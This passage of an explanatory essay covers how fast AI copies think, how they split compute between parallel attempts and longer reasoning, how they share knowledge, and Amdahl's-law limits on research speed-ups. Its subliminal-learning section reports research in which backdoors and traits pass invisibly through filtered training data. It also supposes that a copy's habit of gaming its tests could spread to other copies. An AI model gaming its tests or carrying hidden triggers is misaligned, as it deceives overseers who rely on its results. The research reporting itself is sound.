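| Thought at 4,200 words a minute | 0.6 | 8 |
| One-hour software tasks, at GPT-5's token counts | 0.2 to 1.9 | 2.7 to 27 |
| The same tasks, counted over a calendar week | 0.8 to 8 | 11 to 113 |

The task-based rows are the best guide to s, but they apply GPT-5's token counts to newer models, which may need fewer. If some of the counted tokens are text the model read, the real times would be shorter, because a model reads many tokens at once. The rows also leave out time spent running tools, which would make the real times longer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes tests by Cerebras in which Ultrafast completed a set of office tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If its tokens came 14 times as fast, about 12% of the original time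 went on things other than writing them, and even a model that wrote tokens instantly would have finished less than nine times as fast. That share would be larger in research that waits for experiments.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of 2023

In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens a second, almost exactly the usual figure for human thought. Steinhardt forecast that language models in 2030 would process words at five times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, with a middle range from half to twenty times. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 passed the five-times mark in 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 27 times, above the top of the range. Steinhardt expected little practical benefit from going beyond five times, but companies now sell faster modes at premium prices.

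Steinhardt's second forecast was that a developer could raise the speed to 125 times human pace by accepting a fivefold loss of total output. He assumed that cutting output by a factor of k makes each copy k² times faster, if the operator splits the multiplications into small blocks across many chips. By this rule, the tenfold speed-up that Shan and colleagues measured should have cut output by a factor of about 3, but it cut output by a factor of 30. Steinhardt wrote in 2022 that delays between chips would eventually break the rule, but he left them out of the formula, and on current chips they matter much sooner than his estimates suggest. He calculated that a model like Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, would take 0.7 milliseconds per token on a cluster of A100s, or about 1,400 tokens a second. That is several times Erdil's maximum for a model of that size on newer chips.

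Ultrafast nevertheless reaches 90 times human pace by the same measure, using a different kind of chip. Mercury 2 reaches 129 times, but it is not among the most capable models. Steinhardt's forecasts of words per minute have thus held up well, and if anything were too low, but what they imply about thinking speed has changed. He warned that models were wordy, so each of their words accomplished less than a word of human thought, and he thought developers could train this away. Instead, developers trained models to reason at length before answering. By Epoch AI's two conversions, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same hour of work.

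### How fast a copy could become

Today's limits on speed come largely from particular chips and programs. Steinhardt put the unavoidable delay at about 1.5 microseconds per multiplication. With 160 successive multiplications per token, that would limit a model to around 4,200 tokens a second, but better hardware could shorten the delay. The physical limit on speed is much higher. A signal in a cable covers a metre in about 5 nanoseconds, so 200 exchanges over that distance would take one microsecond. If that were the only delay for each token, a model could produce a million tokens a second.

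The number of sequential steps also depends on the model's design. Some models, including PaLM, compute two parts of each layer in parallel, which can cut the exchanges from four to two. A wider network with fewer layers would also be faster, because in Erdil's model the minimum time per token grows in proportion to the number of layers but more slowly with their width. Nobody knows how few layers a model could have and still do a researcher's work.

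*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ten ways to reduce delays, including wiring a model's weights permanently into a chip and compressing its reasoning into fewer steps. It suggests that together they might cut the time for a programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. This is a guess, because nobody has combined these methods, and some of them would probably make the model less capable.

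Progress on standard hardware has been much slower. Erdil's maximum for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. If the first model able to do a researcher's whole job were a dense model with 100 times as many weights, it would run ten times slower on the same chips under the square-root rule.

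## Dividing computing power between more copies and longer thinking

A laboratory with a million tokens to use on one problem can give them all to a single copy or divide them among a hundred copies that make separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each. At GPT-6 Astra's 52 tokens a second, the single copy needs more than five hours, while the hundred copies finish in a little over three minutes. The short attempts also take less computation, because the total rereading of working text grows with the square of its length. Together, they need about a hundredth as much rereading as the single long attempt. Longer thinking therefore has to produce better answers to justify the extra time and computation.

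Repeated sampling means giving the same problem to many copies of a model. Each copy works on the whole problem independently, and their answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The final answer can be chosen by majority vote, which takes the most common answer, or by a verifier, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a second model that scores answers. The alternative is a long chain of thought, in which one copy reasons step by step before it answers, or revises its earlier attempts. The two approaches can also be combined by having several copies each think at length.

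### The chance of at least one success

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99%. When p is small, an even chance takes about 0.7 ÷ p attempts, which is 70 at p = 1% and 7,000 at p = 0.01%.

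Because p differs from problem to problem, an average success rate is a poor predictor of how many problems more attempts will solve. A model that solves half of a test at the first attempt might have p = 50% on every problem, and ten attempts would then solve 99.9% of them. Or it might always solve one half and never the other, in which case nine of the ten attempts would be wasted. Real tests fall between these two cases. The table uses an invented test of 100 problems, where p is 50% for 40 problems, 5% for 30, 0.1% for 20 and one in a million for the last ten.

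| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, on average | 22 | 52 | 72 | 83 | 90 | 91 |

The first tenfold increase adds 30 solved problems and the last adds one. By then, only the problems with p near zero are left, and because all the copies have the same weights, nearly all of them fail on such a problem.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this curve in *Large Language Monkeys*, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves "coverage". On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one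 attempt. Several attempts by a cheap model could also cost less than one by an expensive model. Five attempts per bug by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while one attempt per bug by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But the Pythia models, an older family with less training on code, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

### Recognising a success

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. For software bugs and formal proofs, a program checks the attempts. For ordinary mathematics problems with no such program, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as attempts by the model Llama-3-8B increased from 100 to 10,000 per problem. The best method of picking one answer from those attempts gave the right answer on 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and only 41.4% with 10,000.

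Majority voting cannot find a right answer that turns up rarely. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each copy picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of 101 copies is then right about 98% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 2% of the time.

A verifier that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose right answers always pass the check, wrong ones pass with probability f, and the copies keep trying until something passes. Then:

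chance that the accepted answer is right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p and f both at 1%, this is about 50%. If p falls to 0.1% and f stays at 1%, it is 9%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so a larger workforce does not raise this figure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument for programming problems whose tests cover too few cases. It found that weaker models produce more wrong programs that pass the tests, and that the best number of attempts is often below ten when such programs do harm.

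Mistakes of this kind are common. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same program. In the contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the set lists as correct. In mathematics, faulty reasoning can produce a correct final number. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that such cases persist with more attempts and are more frequent on harder problems. They seem rare on grade-school problems, since Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought with correct answers and judged over 90% sound.

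More searching can lower accuracy when the scores guiding it are flawed. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a second model to score each step of a solution, and extended only the partial solutions with the best scores. On easy questions, accuracy fell as they used more computing power for the search. Some of the chosen solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others had only one or two steps.

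In AI research, parallel attempts should therefore help most on tasks where a machine can check the results, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. There is no such test for whether a research direction deserves six months of work. A hundred copies can propose a hundred directions, but somebody still has to choose among them, and a bad choice may take months to show.

### Problems whose steps must follow one another

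Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that more parallel computation is not enough for many important problems. They give the example of Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so ten people could share the work, but in a hard one each number depends on the one before.

Their definition comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. It uses networks of simple logic gates, where width is the number of gates working side by side and depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. A problem is parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size. For a million inputs, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400. A problem that needs more depth is inherently serial. One example is predicting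 Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which eight simple rules set each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. In general, nobody knows how to find the thousandth row without working through the 999 before it.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, so they perform the same number of successive steps for each token however hard the question is. Theorists have shown that without a chain of thought, such a model can solve only problems that a constant-depth network can solve. A chain of thought removes this limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T steps of reasoning, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. The chain has to be long, though. *The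 Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain as long as the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on serial problems.

These theorems describe what a model could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find. They also rest on an assumption that most theorists accept but nobody has proved, that some problems with reasonably fast solutions cannot be made parallel. Liu and colleagues add that their argument applies to the general case, but most instances that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models built on a constant-depth network gain no serial power from extra revision passes. If this holds for text-diffusion models such as Mercury 2, part of their speed comes from doing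 less serial computation, unless they write long answers in successive passages.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off directly in *Let Me Think!* with a maze-like task. The model gets a shuffled list of links between numbered points that form two separate networks. It must say which of two end points connects to a given starting point, so a random guess is right half the time. The path runs through a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. The researchers trained small models to write out either only the shortest path or a full search, including wrong turns.

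The full-search model solved every problem. The shortest-path model could not see which way to go at a junction, and its chance of a valid path matched that of picking at random:

p = 1 ÷ (3 × 4^(d − 1))

Here d is the number of sections in the maze. At d = 5, p is 1 in 768, so it takes about 530 short attempts to have an even chance of getting a valid path, and each further section multiplies that number by four. For any fixed total of tokens, one longer chain beat many shorter ones. Three larger open models showed a similar pattern and did no better than guessing until their chains reached about a thousand tokens. The task was built to favour length, but even here parallel attempts became the better use of tokens once the chains were long enough.

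### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Longer thinking can instead lower accuracy on tasks designed to mislead. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits a person has if they have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but each question also contained one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of code. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% when it reasoned little and 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers per question and sorted them by length. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

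In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. A few worked examples largely corrected this. The failures also varied between models. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the questions with code snippets, and performance on standard arithmetic tests did not decline. Longer thinking can therefore make answers worse, but the experiments do not show how often this happens in ordinary work.

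In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on ordinary competition mathematics. They collected 20 answers to each question from each model and compared the shortest, a random one and the longest. The table gives the average accuracy on three competitions.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
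|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

A long answer may be the result of a mistake, though, since a copy that has gone wrong keeps backtracking. The same models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, so cutting every chain short would presumably make them get the hard ones wrong. Training a 32-billion-weight model on short, random or long chains was a better test of cause and effect. The model scored 57.9%, 56.3% and 56.0% respectively, much smaller differences than those in the table.

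Hassid and colleagues used this pattern to design a method for running parallel copies. An operator starts k attempts, stops the rest when the first three finish, and takes a vote among those three. This method beat ordinary majority voting at every compute budget they tried and was up to 33% faster. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several hard mathematics problems, accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then declines.

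### Comparisons at equal budgets

Snell and colleagues made an early comparison of the two ways to use a fixed amount of computation. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers and tested it on 500 competition problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. A series of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of the two worked best on harder ones, perhaps because a hard question may need a different approach rather than a better version of the first one. Choosing the split by difficulty gave better results than purely parallel attempts while using up to four times less computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256. This comparison excludes the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question. Revision also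 turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, so they picked the best version from the series instead of the last.

More recent results for reasoning models conflict. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) covers a model that solves about 34% of contest programming problems in a single answer of 60,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, independent attempts reached about 45%, and rounds of checking and refining one solution reached about 49%. Combining the two worked best, with 16 rounds of refinement in each of up to 16 parallel threads. The combined system beat GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting by a wide margin. It used up to 7.6 million tokens, about 127 times as many as a single answer.

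*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, finds that parallel attempts do better than sequential ones across Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It attributes this mainly to independent attempts exploring more varied solutions. The two papers may be comparing different things. A copy that checks its solution before refining it gains new information, whereas a copy that writes a new answer while looking at earlier ones can easily repeat them.

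The choice also depends on whether tokens or time are limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one 32-billion-weight model on mathematics problems in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. Longer chains of reasoning gave more accuracy per token, but voting among parallel attempts reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

Nearly all of these comparisons use mathematics or programming contests, which have short, definite answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) similarly criticises earlier work for using only narrow settings to compare a weaker model given extra computation with a stronger model answering once. Research tasks that last days are even less like the tasks in these experiments.

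### Models trained to think in parallel

Independent attempts waste computing power because many repeat the same early steps. Developers have therefore begun to train models to branch within one line of reasoning. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) treats reasoning as a graph in which each step depends only on certain earlier steps, so steps that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. The computing power used then depends on the total number of tokens, while the waiting time depends on the longest path through the graph, called its serial depth.

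The training data for one such model suggests how much of a solution can run in parallel. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) reworked 959 mathematics solutions into branching form. The average solution had 11,143 tokens, and its longest path had 8,278. Even unlimited copies would finish it only 1.35 times as fast as one copy writing the same tokens in order. In a larger set of 17,491 solutions that the model wrote itself, the figure was 1.22. Better training might allow more of the reasoning to run in parallel, but most of it had to happen in sequence in these examples.

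*PaCoRe* (2026) uses rounds of parallel reasoning to get past the limit on how much text a model can work with at once. In each round, many copies work on the problem, and the system compresses their findings into short messages that become the starting point for the next round. The developers report that their model of 8 billion weights scored higher than GPT-5 on a 2025 mathematics competition, using the equivalent of millions of tokens per problem. The model needed training to combine the findings. On programming problems, a similar model without this training gained nothing from the extra computation.

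### When each choice wins

Suppose a short attempt succeeds with probability p, and one ten times as long succeeds with probability P. With a reliable verifier, ten short attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, so the long attempt is better only if P is higher than that. If p is 2%, P has to exceed 18%. If p is 30%, P has to exceed 97%, which longer thinking will rarely achieve. With no way to tell good answers from bad, ten short attempts are no better than one, so the long attempt is better whenever P exceeds p. Voting falls between these two cases and helps when the right answer is also the most common one.

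More copies are therefore the better choice when each attempt has a fair chance of success, a machine can check the result and time is short. Longer thinking is better when the steps depend on one another, so that short attempts almost always fail, or when nobody can easily check the answers. It stops being better once a copy starts repeating itself or following irrelevant details. Neither choice helps much on the hardest questions, where Snell and colleagues found that using the extra computation to train a larger model helped more.

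Research involves long chains of dependent steps, only some of which have good automatic checks. A sensible operator would first give each copy enough tokens for a reasonable chance of success and then add parallel attempts. Thousands of attempts might be worthwhile for code with thorough tests, but for deciding what to study next, the number is limited by how many proposals somebody can properly assess.

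## How copies share what one of them learns

Suppose a hundred copies are working on the same project and one discovers that a data file is corrupted. The other 99 don't know, because the discovery exists only in that copy's working text. It can reach them in ways ranging from a line in a shared file to a change in the weights that all copies use.

### Notes and shared code

The simplest way for copies to share what they learn is to write it down. At 52 tokens a second, a copy writes a 500-token note in about ten seconds, and the others can read it when they start their next task. Text works between any two models, people can check it, and a wrong note is easy to delete. But a note leaves out whatever the writer did not put into words, such as a sense of which results look suspicious that it developed by reading a thousand logs.

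The notes can also add up to more text than one copy can load. If a million copies each wrote one 100-token lesson a day, they would produce 100 million tokens a day, and a working text of a million tokens could hold 1% of that. Copies therefore have to search a store of notes and load only the relevant ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems have developed from read-only document search into long-term memory that agents can also write to. But a copy has to know what to search for, and one that is about to open the corrupted file has no reason to look for a warning.

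A skill library stores working programs as well as advice. Voyager, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft, saved each program that worked and built new ones from old ones. It could use the library in a new game world. A stored program can be tested, and it does the same thing for every copy that runs it, but many research skills are hard to write as a program. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a commercial version called Skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that its models load when a task calls for them.

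### Passing on internal states

Each copy stores a record of its working text, called the KV cache, which holds a set of numbers for each token. A copy that receives another's cache doesn't have to read the text, and identical copies can use each other's caches without conversion. Operators already reuse caches this way when many requests to one model begin with the same document. For a model like Mistral Large 2, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, compared with roughly 400 kilobytes for the text. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would move the cache in under a second.

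Copying a cache is a good way to turn one experienced agent into fifty, but a bad way to combine what two agents know. Each token's entry in the cache depends on all the text before it, so joining the caches of two copies that read different documents gives a record that neither copy would have produced.

A model can't directly use a different model's cache, so Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network for each pair of models to convert the sender's cache and blend it into the receiver's. They first checked that a cache can store what a model learns from examples. A model answered 58.4% of test questions correctly without worked examples and 63.4% after reading them. When the researchers deleted the examples' part of the cache and kept only the question's part, the score was still 62.3%, so most of the benefit was already stored in the question's part.

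Across several pairs of models, sending caches gave about 3% to 5% higher average accuracy than sending text and was 2.5 times as fast. In one pair, the exchange took 0.45 seconds instead of 1.6 because the sender did not have to write an 80-token explanation. The models had at most 14 billion weights and the tests were multiple-choice, so the benefit for long research tasks is unknown. Translating caches between different models was still a research topic in July 2026, when *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) appeared.

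### Training on pooled experience

Developers have to change the weights if they want every copy to learn a lesson without each one reading it. They can collect records of what the copies did, train one model on them, and send the new weights to every machine. Training on everything the copies wrote would need about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so developers have a strong reason to train on only some of the records.

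Reinforcement learning automates the selection when a program can score the results. Many copies attempt a task, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. All the copies can then learn to use a trick that only one in a thousand found by chance.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In its richer form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. There may be 50,000 of these at each step, whereas ordinary text shows only the token the teacher chose. Distillation can also fill the gaps in a record of someone else's decisions if the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. The student is then corrected in the situations it actually gets into. This is called on-policy distillation, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*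 that developers increasingly use it in the later stages of training.

### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that sharing knowledge through weights gives digital minds a decisive advantage over people. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he describes thousands of identical agents that each study a different dataset and then average their weight changes, so that each learns from all the datasets. People can't do this, because one brain's connection strengths are of no use in another brain. A human learner has to imitate the teacher instead, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

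A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to notes on one of Hinton's talks (TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*). Copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average, he says in an interview excerpt (CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*), so one exchange would equal ten billion sentences. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, a researcher's blog post, puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits a second. At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take between 530 and 810 years of continuous talking. In a 2025 lecture, Hinton called digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information" (University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*). He has also said that this difference is what got him worried about AI (Kalvapalle, 2024).

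These figures measure the size of the message, which can be far larger than the amount learned. Suppose a copy learns from a million tokens of new experience. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the whole experience contains at most 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. The resulting weight change may fill two terabytes, but it cannot contain more information about the world than the experience did. The developers could send the two megabytes as text, but sending the weight change means the receiver doesn't have to repeat the learning.

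Hinton's account is accurate for training, but not for the copies that work for customers. In a large training run, many machines hold the same weights, process different batches of text, and average their weight changes after every step, so one model can learn from far more text than a person could read. The OhmyNews essay *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that the copies working for customers do not learn in real time, and that an assistant that seems to remember a conversation is only rereading stored text. It adds that one server's experience may call for raising a weight and another's for lowering it. Training runs deal with such conflicts all the time, but their copies are never more than one step apart.

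### When averaging works

A toy network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a × b, and its task is to multiply by 4. One copy has learned a = 4 and b = 1, and another has learned a = 1 and b = 4. Both are right, but averaging their weights gives a = b = 2.5, which multiplies by 6.25. If both copies had started from about a = b = 2 and moved only a little, one to a = 2.1 and b = 1.9 and the other to a = 1.9 and b = 2.1, each would multiply by 3.99, and averaging their weights would give a network that multiplies by exactly 4.

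In 2017, McMahan and colleagues at Google averaged the weights of pairs of small image-recognition networks that had trained on different data. The average did better than either network when the two had started from the same random weights, but much worse when they had started from different ones. Their method, federated averaging, therefore sends all copies the same weights, lets them train separately for a short time, averages the results, and repeats the process from the average. Training separately for longer would make the copies more useful to each other, since each would have learned more that the others lack, but it would also make them harder to average.

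Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand learns something and the others' weights don't move in that direction, the average contains a thousandth of the change. This matters less in training, because the process can repeat until the averaged model learns the lesson. But averaging would mostly erase a lesson that one working copy learned only once.

Model merging, which combines finished models, can avoid this by adding their changes together. The developer subtracts the base model's weights from each specialist's and adds the differences to the base. This keeps each change at full strength, but changes to the same weights can interfere with each other, and the developer has to test the merged model to find out how badly. Merging needs no further training. Meta has used it, averaging several trained versions of its Llama 3 models.

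The table compares the channels. The times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Channel | What is sent | Time to reach the others | What is lost | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and files | Hundreds or thousands of tokens | Seconds | Whatever the writer left out | Everyday |
| Skill libraries | Programs and instructions | Seconds, plus testing | Skills that nobody can write down | Everyday |
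| KV cache, same model | Gigabytes of internal state | About a second | Very little, but two states do not combine | Common for shared documents |
| KV cache, different models | Translated internal state | Under a second in small tests | Part of what the sender computed | Research |
| Training on pooled experience | Selected records, then new weights | Days to months | Discarded records and some older skills | Standard for new models |
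| Averaging weight updates | One number per weight | Seconds per step | Rare and conflicting lessons | Standard within training runs |
| Distillation | The teacher's text or probabilities | Hours to weeks | Skills the training text does not call for | Common in training |
| Merging | Differences between weights | Minutes, plus testing | Changes that interfere | Some released models |

### Continual learning in 2026

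Copies would need continual learning, which is training that continues as new tasks and facts arrive, to learn on the job and share every lesson through their weights. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages old skills because they depend on the same weights. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models with one to seven billion weights lost knowledge and reasoning ability as training continued, and the larger models lost more. Later training can also erode a model's safety training.

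But forgetting is partly manageable. Hou and colleagues also describe a method that mixes a small amount of old training text into the new. A model of 10 billion weights trained this way absorbed new material and forgot almost nothing. Another study they cite found that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the same model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned three unrelated tasks in sequence: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved the finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation finished at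 or above the starting level on all three tasks. It trains the model on the new task while pulling it towards its own earlier answers.

The second experiment used facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The distillation methods did poorly, presumably because keeping a model close to its earlier answers also preserves the outdated ones. Reinforcement learning updated facts best, but it was sensitive to errors in the scores. So the method that best protected old knowledge was poor at correcting it, and a research workforce needs to do both. These results come from a small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

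Opinions differ on how hard the remaining problem is. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so he has a stake in the answer. Hou and colleagues see the field moving towards systems that combine weight changes with memories and skill libraries outside the model. That is a reasonable response to the difficulty of changing weights safely, but it means that copies share much of what they learn through stores that each copy has to search and read.

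Even a perfect learning method would not settle which lessons are true. If copies try 1,000 useless changes to a training recipe and each has a 5% chance of looking helpful by luck, they will report about 50 false discoveries. A mistake trained into the weights reaches every copy in the next update, along with the useful lessons, whereas a human laboratory's mistake spreads slowly and colleagues elsewhere may notice it first. Developers can restore the previous weights, which no human profession can do, but they then lose the useful lessons too. They also have to test each new version for damage to old skills before thousands of copies depend on it. Frequent updates could therefore be expensive even when the training itself costs little.

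### Subliminal learning

Copies can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers.
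4. A student with the same original weights trains on about 10,000 of these answers.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that the two models share. The teacher is the base model plus a small change, and the student is the base model without it. Training the student to match the teacher's output, on almost any subject, pushes it towards the same change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites follow-up work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) spread in the same way.

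Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. The effect also depended on whether the instructions at the top of the text were the same in training and testing. A student's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 97.9% when the instructions matched, but stayed below 20% when they differed. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model.

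Tang and colleagues also tested how much the shared starting point matters. They counted the students who showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and measured how large the increase was among the students they counted.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
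| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families. An AI workforce would consist of identical copies, between which transfer is strongest.

Filtering for suspicious content would not stop this, since the numbers contain none, but scrambling the data might. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. If a copy picked up a habit of gaming its tests, training other copies on its work could spread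 the habit even after a filter had removed every visible instance of it. Nobody has shown how often this would happen with the mixed data that companies train on.

### The burden of knowledge

Human researchers spend years learning what their field already knows. The economist Ben Jones calls this the burden of knowledge, in a 2009 paper of that name. As a field advances, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, Jones found that the age at which they made their famous contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Every newcomer has to learn the field from the beginning, and most of what an expert has learned is lost at retirement.

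The developer pays for training only once, so the training cost per copy falls as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI suggests that if millions of digital workers learned from their work and pooled the results, AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do and quickly pick up skills they lack. This would remove much of Jones's burden, but only for knowledge that gets into the weights. A lesson kept in a file takes computation every time a copy uses it. If a million copies each read a 10,000-token handbook once a day, they process ten billion tokens daily. Reusing one stored cache avoids most of the repeated calculation, but the handbook still takes up part of each copy's context window.

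Specialisation makes sharing harder for copies too. A laboratory could train one group of copies on chip design and another on mathematics, but as their weights diverged, averaging the weights would stop working, and each group's caches would need translating before the other could use them. The specialists would then have to teach each other through text or further training. If the laboratory keeps all copies on one set of weights, sharing stays easy, but the copies also make similar mistakes.

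## Research steps that faster thinking cannot shorten

Copies that think fast and share everything they learn still have to wait for experiments. To find out whether a change to a model's design helps, a researcher usually has to train a model with the change and test it, and the training takes just as long however fast the researcher thinks.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one cycle of research takes ten days, four for thinking and coding, and six for a training run. If copies think and code 30 times faster, the four days shrink to about three hours. The run still takes six days, so research goes only 1.63 times as fast. With infinitely fast thinking, it would go 1.67 times as fast.

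This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described how much extra processors could speed up a computer program:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If thinking and coding take a share f of the original time, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f) as serial speed s grows.

| Share of time spent thinking and coding | Thinking 10 times faster | 30 times faster | Infinitely fast |
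|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 23 | 100 |

The law assumes that the steps in the cycle stay the same and that faster workers only finish their own part sooner. They could instead still spend four days on it and put 30 times as much thought into what to run. The main disagreement about this limit is whether the extra thought would make the six days of training more useful.

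Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends Amdahl's law from time to money. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than staff. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research, that third would cost nothing, and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the freed money on the remaining work gives another 1.5. If AI could take over only half of that third, because the rest pays for things like buildings and microscopes, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

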